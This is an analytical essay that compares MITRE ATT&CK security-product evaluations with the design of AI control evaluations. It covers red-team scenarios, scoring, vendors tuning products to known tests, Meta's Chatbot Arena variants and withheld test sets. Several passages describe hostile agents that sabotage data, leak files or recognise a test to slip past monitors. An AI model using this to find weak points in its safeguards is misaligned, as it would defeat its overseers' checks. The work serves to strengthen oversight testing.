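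The main objection is that testing against known attackers sets only a minimum standard. Any buyer should expect a product to stop last year's attackers, and the 1999 DARPA results showed that a system can do much worse against new ones.

MITRE largely accepts this. Trifiletti reports that Wen Masters, MITRE's vice president of cyber technologies, compared the evaluations to a builder's safety certificate and called them "a mark of readiness, not recognition". The vendor WithSecure also quotes MITRE's advice that the evaluations are a starting point.

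The objection is correct, but a minimum standard is still useful when products fail it. If a product misses a well-documented attack that its vendor knew was coming, the buyer learns something important and the vendor has a specific fault to fix. A success is much weaker evidence, so imitating known groups is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to show that none remain.

### Choosing scenarios for AI control

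There are so few real incidents that the red team in a control evaluation will have to invent most of its scenarios. The argument from realism is therefore much weaker than it is for MITRE, and the objection about minimum standards is stronger, because a future agent could behave very differently from the few that people have observed.

A control evaluation could document its attacks as MITRE does, stating for each step of a scenario whether an AI system has done it in real use, has done it only in an experiment, or is not known to have done it. Testers should also list their shortcuts, as MITRE did when it skipped the initial break-in in the Sandworm scenario. A regulator could then tell how much of a good result rests on observed behaviour and how much on attacks the red team invented. Invented attacks are still worth testing, and may be the only ones available for the most serious harms.

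The lesson about sample size applies fully here because the arithmetic is the same for any kind of attacker. To show with 95% confidence that safeguards miss fewer than 5% of attacks, a tester needs 59 independent scenarios with no misses. For 1% the number is 299, and for one in 10,000 it is nearly 30,000. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, no realistic number of scenarios will be enough, and the developer will need other evidence, such as proof that the agent has no access to the systems it would need to cause the harm.

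AI testers have an advantage over MITRE, whose staff put months of work into two or three scenarios. Once a red team has prepared an AI model to play the attacker, it can run the model thousands of times. But a thousand runs of one model on one task have the same weakness as 90 sub-steps in two scenarios, because the model is likely to return to the same few ideas. Testers should therefore report the number of separately designed scenarios as well as the number of runs. The scenarios should differ in task, attempted harm and attacker model. Even then, people who work together tend to overlook the same things, so a second red team may add more than another hundred scenarios from the first.

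The difference between techniques and procedures matters just as much for AI. Google DeepMind's list of possible attacks by its own agents has broad headings such as sabotage of work. A monitor that detects an agent deleting research data may not detect one changing a few numbers in it, though both fall under that heading. Testers should try each type of harm in several ways and publish the worst result as well as the average, because an agent trying to cause harm would have reason to look for the weakest point.

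Control evaluations need not follow a fixed script like MITRE's. A red team that can change its plan after each failure will learn more about where the safeguards break. But two such teams will never run quite the same test, which makes it hard to compare developers or to see whether safeguards have improved since last year. A sensible compromise would be to keep a set of fixed scenarios for comparisons, alongside a red team that is free to try anything. The fixed scenarios would have to stay secret between tests, unlike MITRE's plans, or developers could prepare for them.

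## Publishing results without a ranking, 2018 to 2025

Every product in a MITRE round faces the same attack. MITRE publishes what each product did at each sub-step but has never ranked the vendors, though it could easily do so by adding up the detections. It leaves interpretation to vendors, analysts and journalists, whose conclusions often conflict.

### What MITRE publishes

MITRE's staff put a product's response to each sub-step into a category, according to how much the product told its user. Shen and colleagues list the categories for the 2022 round. The examples in this table are invented, for an intruder who copies login details from a computer's memory:

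| Category | What the product showed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No trace of the copying |
| Telemetry | The action happened | A log entry that a program read that part of the memory |
| General | Something malicious happened | An alarm about a suspicious program |
| Tactic | Why the attacker did it | An alarm about an attempt to get login details |
| Technique | Why and how the attacker did it | An alarm about copying login details from memory |

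A product gets "not applicable" if it has no sensor for the type of computer under attack. Telemetry and every more detailed category count towards visibility, but only general, tactic and technique count towards analytic coverage. MITRE also marks detections that came late or followed a configuration change, in which the vendor altered the product's settings or rules during the test. It adds up the results for each vendor but does not say what a good total would be.

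Readers can check the evidence behind each result. A guide from MITRE Engenuity (2022) shows how to get from a description of the attacker to a single sub-step, which comes with the category, the criteria for it, the data the product used and a screenshot of what the user would have seen. Readers can also download the results and analyse them with their own software. The guide recommends weighing the results alongside cost, resources and other requirements.

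The meaning of a category can change between rounds. In 2022, "none" meant that the product had no data about the action. In 2025, according to Sophos, it meant that the product had raised no alarm, though it might have recorded something. The numbers of misses in those two rounds therefore measure different things.

### Why MITRE does not rank products

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the tests as a collaboration, "not a competitive analysis". MITRE Engenuity staff worked with each vendor separately and assessed how the product detected threats "in their own way". Lex Crumpton told Dark Reading that the aim was more to improve products and their users' defences than to grade the products. This helps explain why MITRE lets vendors adjust their products during the test.

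MITRE's other main reason for not ranking products is that buyers have different needs. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, by Forrester, which advises companies on buying technology, gives the example of looking through files and folders, which both intruders and employees do. MITRE puts a product that recognises this technique every time in its most detailed category, but some companies would prefer a product that only records it.

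The test conditions are a further reason for caution. CrowdStrike quotes MITRE as saying the results show what users could do "under perfect circumstances", when they know what the attacker did and the network has no distracting background activity. The product that does best in those conditions may not do best on a busy network.

In 2020, Trend Micro, one of the participants, suggested that MITRE left readers to interpret the results partly to "pick fewer fights". That motive would have been understandable after the NSS Labs lawsuits. Trend Micro also accepted another reason, which was that customers work in different ways.

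The policy does not forbid comparisons. According to Forrester, MITRE Engenuity said that other organisations could publish their own analyses, which it would neither endorse nor validate. By 2021 it also offered an online tool that put vendors' results side by side.

### Scores and claims from outside MITRE

That tool came too late for readers of the first round. *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Data* reports that Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, found no easy way to compare vendors, so it built its own database from MITRE's files. Josh Zelonis, then an analyst at Forrester, wrote a program to summarise the results and released what he called a "simple score".

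In Forrester's *Initial Thoughts From Round 2 Of MITRE's Enterprise ATT&CK Evaluation*, he called the score one of his biggest regrets because people were still using it to show who had the best product. He named "The end user" as the winner of round two and said he thought each product suited a particular kind of buyer.

Zelonis published several separate measures for round two, but even these required judgement. Some vendors had their own security experts watch the test and report what they found. Zelonis ignored those reports because experts' findings on a small, clean network are weak evidence of what a customer would experience. He also ignored detections that followed a configuration change. If a sub-step had no other detection, he counted it as a miss, so his count of misses was higher than in MITRE's published results. Both decisions were reasonable for someone buying software, but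 a company that also planned to hire the vendor's experts might have wanted to count their findings.

Some vendors claimed victory even though the results were published without a ranking. After the second round, CrowdStrike announced its product's "dominance", citing 100% detection across all 19 phases of the attack. Within minutes of the next results being released in 2021, another vendor emailed Forrester to say that it had "dominated" the evaluation.

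CrowdStrike again claimed 100% that year, this time for detection coverage of 20 steps, which were made up of 174 sub-steps. A product could have supported that claim with one alarm per step, which would have flagged only 20 sub-steps, or 11%. CrowdStrike's product did better, but Shen and colleagues found that it recorded nothing for 22 sub-steps and raised no alarm for 88 of the other 152. They considered the company's claim inconsistent with MITRE's results.

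CrowdStrike defended counting steps by saying that its software combined weak signals into a single incident, which cut the number of separate alarms by 90%, and that security staff have no time to sift through long lists of alarms. An alarm early in a step may be enough for a person to find the rest. But a buyer could not tell from "100% detection coverage" that CrowdStrike was counting steps, or that its product had no record of about one sub-step in eight. CrowdStrike mentioned the 174 sub-steps in its announcement but did not say how many its product had missed.

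In 2022, an article on the technology news site TechSpective compared vendors' selective claims to praising a baseball player for his batting average in home games on Thursdays. It then said that another vendor, Cybereason, had achieved the best results in the history of the evaluations, and invited readers to Cybereason's webinar. SentinelOne meanwhile advertised 108 detections out of 109, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025).

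By 2023, several vendors were claiming 100% at once:

- Palo Alto Networks' *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* (2023) claimed that no other vendor had achieved both full protection and full analytic coverage. Its figures excluded late detections and configuration changes.
- CrowdStrike claimed 100% tactic and technique coverage over all 143 sub-steps.
- Cynet claimed 100% detection, counting 19 steps.
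- SentinelOne claimed 100% prevention and 100% detection, as reported by Jacob (2023), in *SentinelOne® achieves 100 percent Prevention and Detection in MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation*.

The seemingly contradictory claims by Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike could both be true because Palo Alto Networks attached conditions to its own. Techzine instead attributes the discrepancy to CrowdStrike and Microsoft counting some actions their products only logged. That does not fit CrowdStrike's statement, since merely logging an action does not qualify as a tactic or technique detection.

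SentinelOne's claim is harder to reconcile with the data. A table in eSecurity Planet (2023) lists SentinelOne's visibility as 88.11%, or 126 of the 143 sub-steps. The most likely explanation is that SentinelOne, like Cynet, counted whole steps. The same table lists five vendors at 100%.

The products differed considerably. Techzine puts the average detection result in 2023 at 73%. Buyers who read only the announcements would have known little about these differences, even though most of the claims were defensible on some reading of the data.

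Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) warned buyers that a vendor with a perfect result had probably shown only the flattering parts, used settings too strict for real work, or treated the exercise as a competition. Vendors became a little more restrained the next year. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) found that several still advertised 100% in particular categories but avoided declaring outright victory.

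### How the choice of formula changes the order

An honest analyst also has to choose what to count. Shen and colleagues used three main formulas to compare products:

- **Visibility** = sub-steps with any recorded data ÷ all sub-steps
- **Analytic coverage** = sub-steps flagged as malicious ÷ visible sub-steps
- **Confidence** = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) ÷ (4 × visible sub-steps), where each category name stands for the number of sub-steps in that category.

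They divided analytic coverage by visible sub-steps, whereas MITRE counts it over the whole attack. This makes a large difference to two products in the 2020 round, from CrowdStrike and FireEye:

| Measure | CrowdStrike | FireEye |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility (all sub-steps) | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| Analytic coverage (visible sub-steps) | 46.2% | 90.3% |
| Analytic coverage (all sub-steps) | about 40% | about 71% |

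The last row is the product of the first two. For CrowdStrike, 0.874 × 0.462 is about 0.40. CrowdStrike's product recorded more of the attack, but FireEye's flagged far more of it as malicious, so either vendor could have produced an accurate chart that ranked itself first.

The figures for CrowdStrike are also slightly inconsistent. If its product raised no alarm for 88 of 152 visible sub-steps, it flagged the other 64, so its analytic coverage of visible sub-steps is 42.1%, not 46.2%. Its coverage of all 174 sub-steps then falls from 40% to 37%. FireEye is well ahead either way. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because Shen and colleagues published counts as well as percentages.

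FireEye's extra alarms did not necessarily make its product better. A company with experienced staff who search through records for intruders might prefer the product that recorded more, while a small company without such staff needs alarms. MITRE's data for that round also did not include the volume of false positives, so they don't show whether FireEye raised many false alarms as well.

The confidence formula gives more weight to alarms that explain the attack. Its result depends on the weights, which Shen and colleagues chose intuitively and said others could adjust. Suppose that two products each record 100 sub-steps. Product A gives a general alarm for every one. Product B identifies the technique in 50 cases and only logs the other 50. Product A's confidence is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%, and product B's is 250 ÷ 400, or 62.5%. Product B scores higher although it raised no alarm for half of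 the sub-steps it recorded. If a general alarm had a weight of three instead of two, product A would score higher, at 75%.

Confidence also excludes any sub-steps the product failed to record, so a product that records ten sub-steps out of 100 and names the technique for each one scores 100%.

All three formulas treat every sub-step as equally important, although some matter more than others. In one 2022 scenario, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that then carried out much of the attack. A product that missed this step would struggle to connect the later actions with the earlier ones. Missing another file, which Microsoft Word loaded, would not have caused that problem. Shen and colleagues therefore also checked whether each product's records formed an unbroken chain on each of the six machines under attack. The records of 25 of the 30 products did, leaving aside the Linux machine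 for products that did not support it. Rapid7's records fell into 13 pieces. A buyer whose staff have to reconstruct attacks may care more about whether the records connect than about any of the percentages.

### Whether MITRE should interpret its results

MITRE's position has merit because no scoring formula suits everyone. After the first round, Elastic's *Putting the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation into context* argued that ATT&CK was a knowledge base and that using it as a universal measuring device was "a recipe for failure". SC Media similarly described the tests as showing how a product works rather than how well. An official score would have required MITRE to decide for every buyer how many extra alarms a more detailed record is worth, and vendors would then have designed their products around its answer.

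But most readers cannot do the analysis themselves. Trend Micro pointed out that even Zelonis's summary made sense only to people who already knew what the categories meant. In 2025, Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reported that many security practitioners still struggled to understand the results because there was so much data and MITRE had not said which outcomes were better. Shen and colleagues argued that the lack of interpretation let vendors twist the results, which defeated the purpose of the tests.

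Formal rankings used the evaluations anyway. Forrester publishes a comparison of vendors called the Forrester Wave. According to Forrester's *How I Apply Third-Party Lab Results In My Security Operations Research*, Zelonis required vendors to take part in MITRE's tests to be included in the Wave on EDR, and his successor kept the rule. A vendor that disliked MITRE's tests therefore risked losing its place in an influential ranking if it skipped them.

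MITRE was right not to rank the products, but it could still have interpreted the results. For example, it could have written that CrowdStrike's product raised an alarm in all 20 steps, flagged 64 of 174 sub-steps and recorded no data for 22, without favouring any particular kind of buyer. MITRE could also have required participating vendors to print such a summary beside any claim about their results. Some vendors might have refused to take part, but the rest could not have advertised 100% without the figures that put it in context.

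### What an AI control test should publish

A regulator could not use a ranking to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, because even the top-ranked safeguards may be inadequate. The regulator could not judge this from tables like MITRE's either without an agreed standard.

Other security testers publish their results differently. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) announced that 11 of 14 products had passed its test that year. The British company SE Labs launched a test called PIVOT in September 2026. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* says the test will compare how different products behave against the same attack. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs will let analysts from Forrester and a similar firm, Gartner, examine the evidence before publication.

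The pass mark is the closest to what a regulator needs. MITRE's argument that users' needs differ partly applies to AI control, since a monitor may be adequate for an agent that drafts reports but inadequate for one that can change the company's security settings. But this is a reason to judge safeguards for a particular use and to state what the agent can access, rather than to avoid judging them.

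The regulator, or another body independent of the developer, should set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise the developer can choose a standard after seeing the results, so that the results meet it. The pass mark should be based on completed harms, such as the share of scenarios in which the attacking model leaked a secret file before anyone stopped it. The share of attack steps detected would be a poor measure, because a monitor could flag nine harmless preparatory steps and miss the leak.

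Testers would also need a third verdict besides pass and fail. Suppose the regulator requires 95% confidence that the safeguards miss fewer than 5% of attacks, and the safeguards stop the attack in all 30 independent scenarios. A developer could advertise this as a 100% success rate. But the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 9.5%, so the test has not shown whether the safeguards meet the standard. The verdict should be "not shown", and it should not count as a pass.

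Agreeing on an acceptable failure rate will be difficult because it depends on how often an agent would attempt the harm, which nobody knows, and on how bad the harm would be. A 5% miss rate may be tolerable for wasted computing time but not for the theft of a model that could help people build weapons. If no regulator has set a standard, the tester should still publish the failure rate and its upper bound for each type of harm, and state that nobody has decided whether they are acceptable. A single average across all harms could hide a failure on a serious one behind good results on minor ones.

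People will repeat the figure the tester puts first without its caveats, as they did with Zelonis's simple score. The tester should therefore write the summary sentence and include the number of failures and the number of scenarios, and the contract should require the developer to quote it in full. For example, "The model completed the theft in 2 of 60 scenarios" is harder to misuse than "97% effective".

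To support that sentence, testers need evidence as detailed as MITRE's. For each scenario, they should record what the monitor saw, whether it raised an alarm, and whether anyone acted on it in time. A log entry that raised no alarm should count as a success only if the developer can show that somebody would have read it before the harm occurred.

Publishing all of this would spoil the scenarios for future tests and could show a hostile model where the safeguards are weak. Drawing on SE Labs' arrangement with outside analysts, the tester could instead publish the verdict, the counts and the method, and give the full records to independent reviewers who have no financial tie to the developer. The reviewers should be free to disagree publicly with the verdict.

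## Products tuned to a test plan known in advance, 2018 to 2026

MITRE's Enterprise rounds are open-book tests, meaning MITRE tells vendors beforehand which attacker it will imitate. In a closed-book test, participants have to work that out from the attack. An open-book score therefore reflects both a product's general ability to detect intruders and its vendor's preparation for one particular attacker. MITRE also lets vendors change their products after a first attempt and try again, so some published scores reflect changes that vendors made after seeing what their products had missed.

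### What vendors can do with advance notice

Knowing the attacker's name helps vendors because MITRE builds its scenarios from public reports that they can read. Sophos compared the 2025 attacks with those reports and found that some matched closely. MITRE's imitation of Mustang Panda used the chain of Windows programs that Trend Micro had described, with a number changed in one of the commands. In another published case, the group opened a hidden connection with a script called startcode.bat, and MITRE did the same with one called CodeHelper.bat. A rule based on the original file name would have missed MITRE's script, but a rule based on the chain of programs would have worked.

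Vendors can use advance notice in three ways:

- They can improve detection in general, for instance by recording a type of event that the product used to ignore. Customers then have better protection against many attackers.
- They can write rules that fit only the test, such as one for a file name in a plan that MITRE has already published.
- They can choose settings that no customer would run, such as an alarm for every compressed file. This costs little on a quiet test network but would swamp analysts in a busy office.

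All three can raise the score, and MITRE's detection categories do not distinguish between them. Testing with an unfamiliar attack would expose a rule that fits only the test, and adding a realistic amount of harmless activity would expose an unusable setting.

VentureBeat reported that vendors had used advance information to game MITRE's tests, but gave no examples. Forrester said that products set to raise alarms about everything had skewed earlier results, and that MITRE made this harder in 2024 by adding harmless activity to the test.

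### Second attempts after a miss

In the 2024 round, according to Forrester, MITRE ran the detection tests first and then gave each vendor a day for changes and retests. Vendors could add detection rules, collect more data or alter what the user sees. MITRE labels any detection that results from these changes a configuration change. Cynet, a regular participant, pointed out that vendors know by then which actions they missed and can alter their settings extensively. It said this made no sense as an imitation of real life, but conceded that it lets vendors correct set-up mistakes. That is useful, since NSS Labs had to withdraw its assessment of CrowdStrike partly because of such a mistake.

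ESET's *Taking down Turla* (2024) describes how ESET used its second attempt in MITRE's 2023 round. Its product detected or at least recorded 111 of the 143 sub-steps. Where the product had recorded a sub-step without raising an alarm, ESET wrote a new detection rule. MITRE repeated the attack and credited the new detections as configuration changes. Because the product had already recorded these sub-steps, the new rules raised its analytic coverage but not its visibility. ESET said the rules would have to prove useful on real-world data before it decided whether to include them in a future version. MITRE's results may therefore include detections that customers never received.

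ESET thought only some of its misses were worth fixing. Many of the missed sub-steps involved compressing, encoding or encrypting data, which ordinary programs do constantly. Tracking all of it would take much more storage and slow the product down. ESET saw more value in watching for programs that pass executable files to each other through "named pipes", a Windows channel for exchanging data, because it expected few false positives. A vendor that cared only about its score would have had reason to add rules for both behaviors.

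In 2025, Sophos advertised that its product raised alarms for all 90 sub-steps, 86 of them at the most detailed level. According to a footnote on its results page, repeated in a press release (Sophos, 2025), these figures come from the "Configuration Change" run. The results page does not give the first-run figure, which could be slightly or much lower. The perfect score shows that the product could detect every action in these attacks after Sophos had a chance to adjust it, but a buyer also needs to know how many it would have detected without that chance.

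By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* claimed 100% detection in the 2024 round with no configuration changes or delays. This is a stronger claim, but vendors still knew the test plan in advance. The configuration change label covers only changes made during the evaluation, so a vendor that writes a detection rule a month earlier gets an ordinary detection without the label.

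### How analysts allow for late changes and human help

Josh Zelonis left detections that depended on configuration changes out of his count for Forrester, because he thought results should reflect what buyers would experience. He assumed that vendors had already tuned their products before the test, which nobody could prevent, but tuning them again halfway through took the results even further from normal use. He still reported these detections separately, because people who investigate break-ins might want to know how much a product can record. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* similarly advised buyers to treat such detections as information only, since a real security team cannot try again on the same attack.

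Shen and colleagues turned the labels into a measure they called quality:

**Quality** = visible sub-steps without a negative label ÷ all visible sub-steps

A negative label means the detection came late or followed a configuration change. In the 2020 round, OpenText and Deep Instinct scored about 60%, while SentinelOne, ReaQta and CyCraft came close to 100%. Stealing passwords saved in Chrome was one of the hardest actions to detect well, with quality averaging 54.2% across the products. This technique depends heavily on the local set-up, and in 2022 only four products could detect techniques of this kind without extra effort.

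The formula can give a higher score to a product that records less. Suppose an attack has 100 sub-steps. Product A records 60 without help and another 20 after a configuration change, so its quality is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Product B records only the same 60, and its quality is 100%. Dividing by all sub-steps would give both products 60%, which describes their unaided performance better. Shen and colleagues also gave late detections and configuration changes the same weight, although a late alarm may still help a customer and a rule used only in the test will not.

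Vendors can also improve their results by using people. In the first round, some had their own experts hunt for the attacker, so in the second round MITRE labeled human detections separately as "MSSP" (managed security service provider, a company that runs security for its customers). Some vendors then tried to show a human detection for everything. Zelonis left these detections out of his count. He noted that the vendors' staff still missed some of the attack, even though he thought the exercise resembled the exam they had probably taken to get the job.

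### The closed-book tests of 2022 and 2024

A managed service includes the provider's staff, who watch the customer's network and report intruders. MITRE tested such services in 2022, in its first closed-book evaluation. It imitated OilRig, a group with links to the Iranian government, without announcing the attacker or the techniques in advance. The attack had 10 steps and 76 sub-steps. It began with a deceptive email, and in the last two steps the attacker stole database backups and then deleted files that could have revealed the theft. According to VentureBeat, the test lasted five days and participants had 24 hours to report what they found.

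In *Crude OilRig*, Donohue describes the evaluation from the perspective of Red Canary, one of the participants. Red Canary used other companies' EDR products and switched off their blocking features so the attack could run to its end. Donohue counts 15 participants, but AMTSO names 16, and VentureBeat also says 16. CrowdStrike reported 75 of the 76 sub-steps, the most of any participant. Red Canary detected 82.9%, or 63 sub-steps. Its worst miss was a file of stolen passwords leaving the network.

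The group's identity did not stay secret for long. Red Canary's analysts suspected OilRig during the first of the ten steps, after noticing a program name from the group's past attacks and a web address that alluded to a Persian poem. They also knew that MITRE usually imitates famous groups. They were almost certain by the third step, when they recognised a password-stealing program. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike identified the group in under 13 minutes. Once participants had identified OilRig, they could consult public reports about it, but they had not been able to write rules for it beforehand.

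For its second round of managed services tests, MITRE (2024) simulated a break-in at an organisation with several subsidiaries. The scenario combined two attackers, the Chinese espionage group menuPass and an affiliate of the ransomware gang ALPHV/BlackCat. They exploited trusted relationships, encrypted data and obstructed recovery. Eleven providers took part, including eight from the 2022 round. MITRE's announcement names the providers but gives no scores.

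Comparing these results directly with open-book ones does not show the effect of advance notice. CrowdStrike reported 98.7% of the sub-steps in the closed-book test of 2022, whereas its product had recorded 87.4% in the open-book round of 2020. But the attacker was different in 2022 and the product was newer. The 2022 test also counted what CrowdStrike's staff reported, not what the software recorded by itself. Red Canary suspected that the attack had begun with a deceptive email but did not report this without direct evidence, so MITRE gave it no credit for that sub-step.

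### How to measure the effect of notice

MITRE could not isolate the effect of notice by running one attack before and after announcing it, because vendors would learn from the first run. A crossover design would avoid this problem. MITRE would prepare two attacks, A and B, and divide the vendors into two groups at random. It would announce only A to one group and only B to the other, and then run both attacks on every product. Vendors could not change their settings between the attacks, and their staff could not help. The results might look like this, with invented figures for average analytic coverage of all sub-steps:

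| Group | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Told about A | 90% | 70% |
| Told about B | 75% | 85% |

The group told about A did 20 percentage points better on the attack it expected than on the other, and the group told about B did 10 points better. The average, 15 points, is the estimated effect of notice. Any difference in the attacks' difficulty cancels out, because it widens the gap in one group by as much as it narrows it in the other. Differences in vendor quality have little effect, since the design compares each vendor with itself.

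With only 11 vendors, as in the 2025 Enterprise round, the estimate would be rough. If the gap varied between vendors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. A 15-point effect would probably be detectable, but a 5-point effect would not.

This design would also show whether a vendor's preparation for A improved its product generally. If it did, the product's score on B should rise too, and the gap will stay small. A large gap would mean that much of the preparation helped only against the announced attacker, and buyers should discount that part of the improvement.

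### Whether tuning is the purpose of the test

One reply is that vendors are supposed to tune their products. MITRE Engenuity says the evaluations motivate vendors to improve by showing them their limitations. MITRE calls the method "purple-teaming" because attackers (red) and defenders (blue) work together. ESET reported that its product's detection on Linux improved between version 1.6, which MITRE tested in one round, and version 1.10, which MITRE tested in the next.

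Reruns can also help a vendor find the cause of a miss. If a new rule alone detects the action, the product was already collecting the necessary data. If no rule works, the vendor has to collect more data, which may be harder and more expensive.

These are good reasons to allow preparation and reruns, but they do not justify advertising the rerun score alone. Sophos would have learned just as much from its misses if it had published the first-run score beside the 100%. A higher score on the same attack also does not show that the product has improved in a way that helps customers. To show that, the vendor would have to ship the change, and the product would have to do better against an attack it had not been tested against.

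### Tuning for an AI leaderboard

AI developers and their critics have had a similar argument about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which ran the site, rated the models from these votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported in its announcement a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded.

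That version was not the one Meta had released. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the experimental model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. The standard version later ranked 32nd. Like Qihoo 360's test settings, the experimental version earned a score that was a poor guide to what ordinary users would get.

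*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. A few large developers could test variants privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they supported their criticism with an experiment. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

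The 17-point difference was due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A developer that keeps only the best of many scores also selects for random errors in its favor. If each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of two identical models' scores will on average be about six points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Meta's variants presumably differed from each other, so Meta would also have been choosing among real differences.

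Singh and colleagues also found signs of narrow tuning. As they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data had only limited benefits on other tasks.

LMArena defended testing before release much as MITRE's supporters defend tuning. According to The Decoder, LMArena said that if such testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* added that all developers could test several variants and that new votes quickly remove the bias from choosing the best one. New votes correct for luck, but they cannot help users who receive a different model from the one that earned the high rating. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers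 to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. The site removes a model if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would require the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Developers could still try 27 versions, but readers would see how many they had tried.

### First runs, reruns and withheld scenarios in AI control

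A tester can also keep the test material secret. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that runs developers' models on unreleased data so that nobody can train on it. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans a public leaderboard that will include measures of uncertainty. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that the first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme therefore does not yet test anything like control. NIST's *FAQs* also warns that scores may not carry over to new tasks. Secret data would not prevent the selection problem found on Chatbot Arena if developers could submit many versions of a model and advertise only the best.

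Tuning is at least as serious a problem for AI control as for security products. A developer that sees a monitor miss an attack can add an instruction about that exact attack, just as ESET could write a rule for a missed sub-step. The developer can also make the monitor more suspicious during the test than engineers would tolerate in daily use. If test scenarios get into training data, the model playing the attacker may recognise the test.

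The tester can still disclose some details in advance. An EDR vendor cannot know who will attack its customers next, but an AI developer knows which model it is deploying and what that model can access. It is therefore realistic to tell the developer which agent the red team will use, but not what the agent will try to do or how.

Control evaluations should keep reruns, because developers need to fix the faults that a test reveals. But the tester should divide its scenarios at random into an open set and a withheld set, and proceed as follows:

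1. The developer fixes the settings of its safeguards and gives the tester a record of them.
2. The tester runs the open scenarios and reports the first-run result.
3. The developer studies the failures and changes the safeguards.
4. The tester repeats the open scenarios, then runs the withheld ones and a sample of ordinary work with the same settings.

Suppose that each set contains 50 scenarios. In the first run, the safeguards stop 30 of the open attacks (60%). In the rerun, they stop all 50 of the open attacks but only 42 of the withheld ones (84%). Because the tester divided the scenarios at random, the rise from 60% to 84% is an estimate of how much the safeguards improved in general. The remaining 16 points probably come from changes that help only with the open scenarios. If the safeguards now flag a large share of ordinary work, some of the general improvement comes from settings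 that the developer will not be able to keep.

A withheld set loses its value once the developer has studied the failures in it, so the tester will need new scenarios for each evaluation, which is expensive. Even a score alone can reveal information about the set if the developer can try again often enough, so the tester should limit the number of attempts and publish all of them. All 59 scenarios needed to show a miss rate below 5% would have to come from the withheld set, because the open ones no longer count after tuning. The tester should also change its scenario writers from time to time, because developers will learn a red team's habits, as Red Canary had learned MITRE's.

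A regulator should base its verdict on the withheld scenarios, because they use attacks the developer has not seen to test the safeguards it will deploy. The first-run result is still worth publishing because it shows how well the developer anticipated attacks before anyone pointed out its mistakes, and a hostile agent would not give the developer a trial run.

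## Measuring whether an attack is stopped, 2020 to 2026

A product can detect every sub-step of an attack and still let the attacker finish. MITRE's first two Enterprise rounds measured only detection, so they could not show which products would have prevented any damage. In the 2020 round, MITRE added protection tests, in which products were allowed to block the attack. Testers then had to decide what counts as stopping an attack, because a product might block a malicious program only after it has stolen passwords.

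### Why detection tests run with blocking off

In a detection test, vendors turn off blocking in their products so that every product faces the same actions. Otherwise, if a product blocked the first malicious file, the attack would end and MITRE would have nothing more to record. A product that missed the file would face the whole attack, and readers would be comparing one result with more than 100.

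The results show how well a product can track an intruder who has got past the first defences. This is useful because some intruders do get past them, and staff then need records to work out which machines the intruder reached.

But the results do not show whether the intruder would have got that far on a customer's network. After the 2024 round, ESET said its software would have blocked the LockBit and CL0P ransomware and a couple of other samples in the first run, and any remaining malware in the second. It credited the blocks in the first run to a product separate from the EDR software under evaluation. The detection test could not confirm or refute these claims. If ESET is right, customers who use both products are safer than its detection results suggest.

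### The nine protection tests of 2022

In a protection test, MITRE records whether the product blocked the attack and at which step. Shen and colleagues analysed the nine protection tests of the 2022 round, in which 22 of the 30 vendors took part:

| Test | Products that blocked the attack | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 2 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 16 of 22 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 54.5% |
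| 5 | 15 of 22 | 68.2% |
| 6 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 7 | 9 of 17 | 52.9% |
| 8 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 9 | 18 of 22 | 81.8% |

Test 7 ran on Linux, which five of the products did not support, and Shen and colleagues left those five out of the calculation. A buyer with Linux servers might prefer to count them as failures, which would lower the rate to 9 of 22, or 41%.

The first two tests have the same block rate, but the products acted at different times. In test 1, an employee opened a Word document that downloaded and ran a malicious file. The file connected the attacker to the computer, changed the computer's settings so that the malware would keep running, and eventually searched Outlook for login details. Shen and colleagues judged that malicious intent was evident once Word had downloaded and run the file. By then 19 products had blocked the attack, most of them when the document opened.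 Two blocked it later and one never did. All three had recorded the attack as a connected chain, so they had the information they needed to block it.

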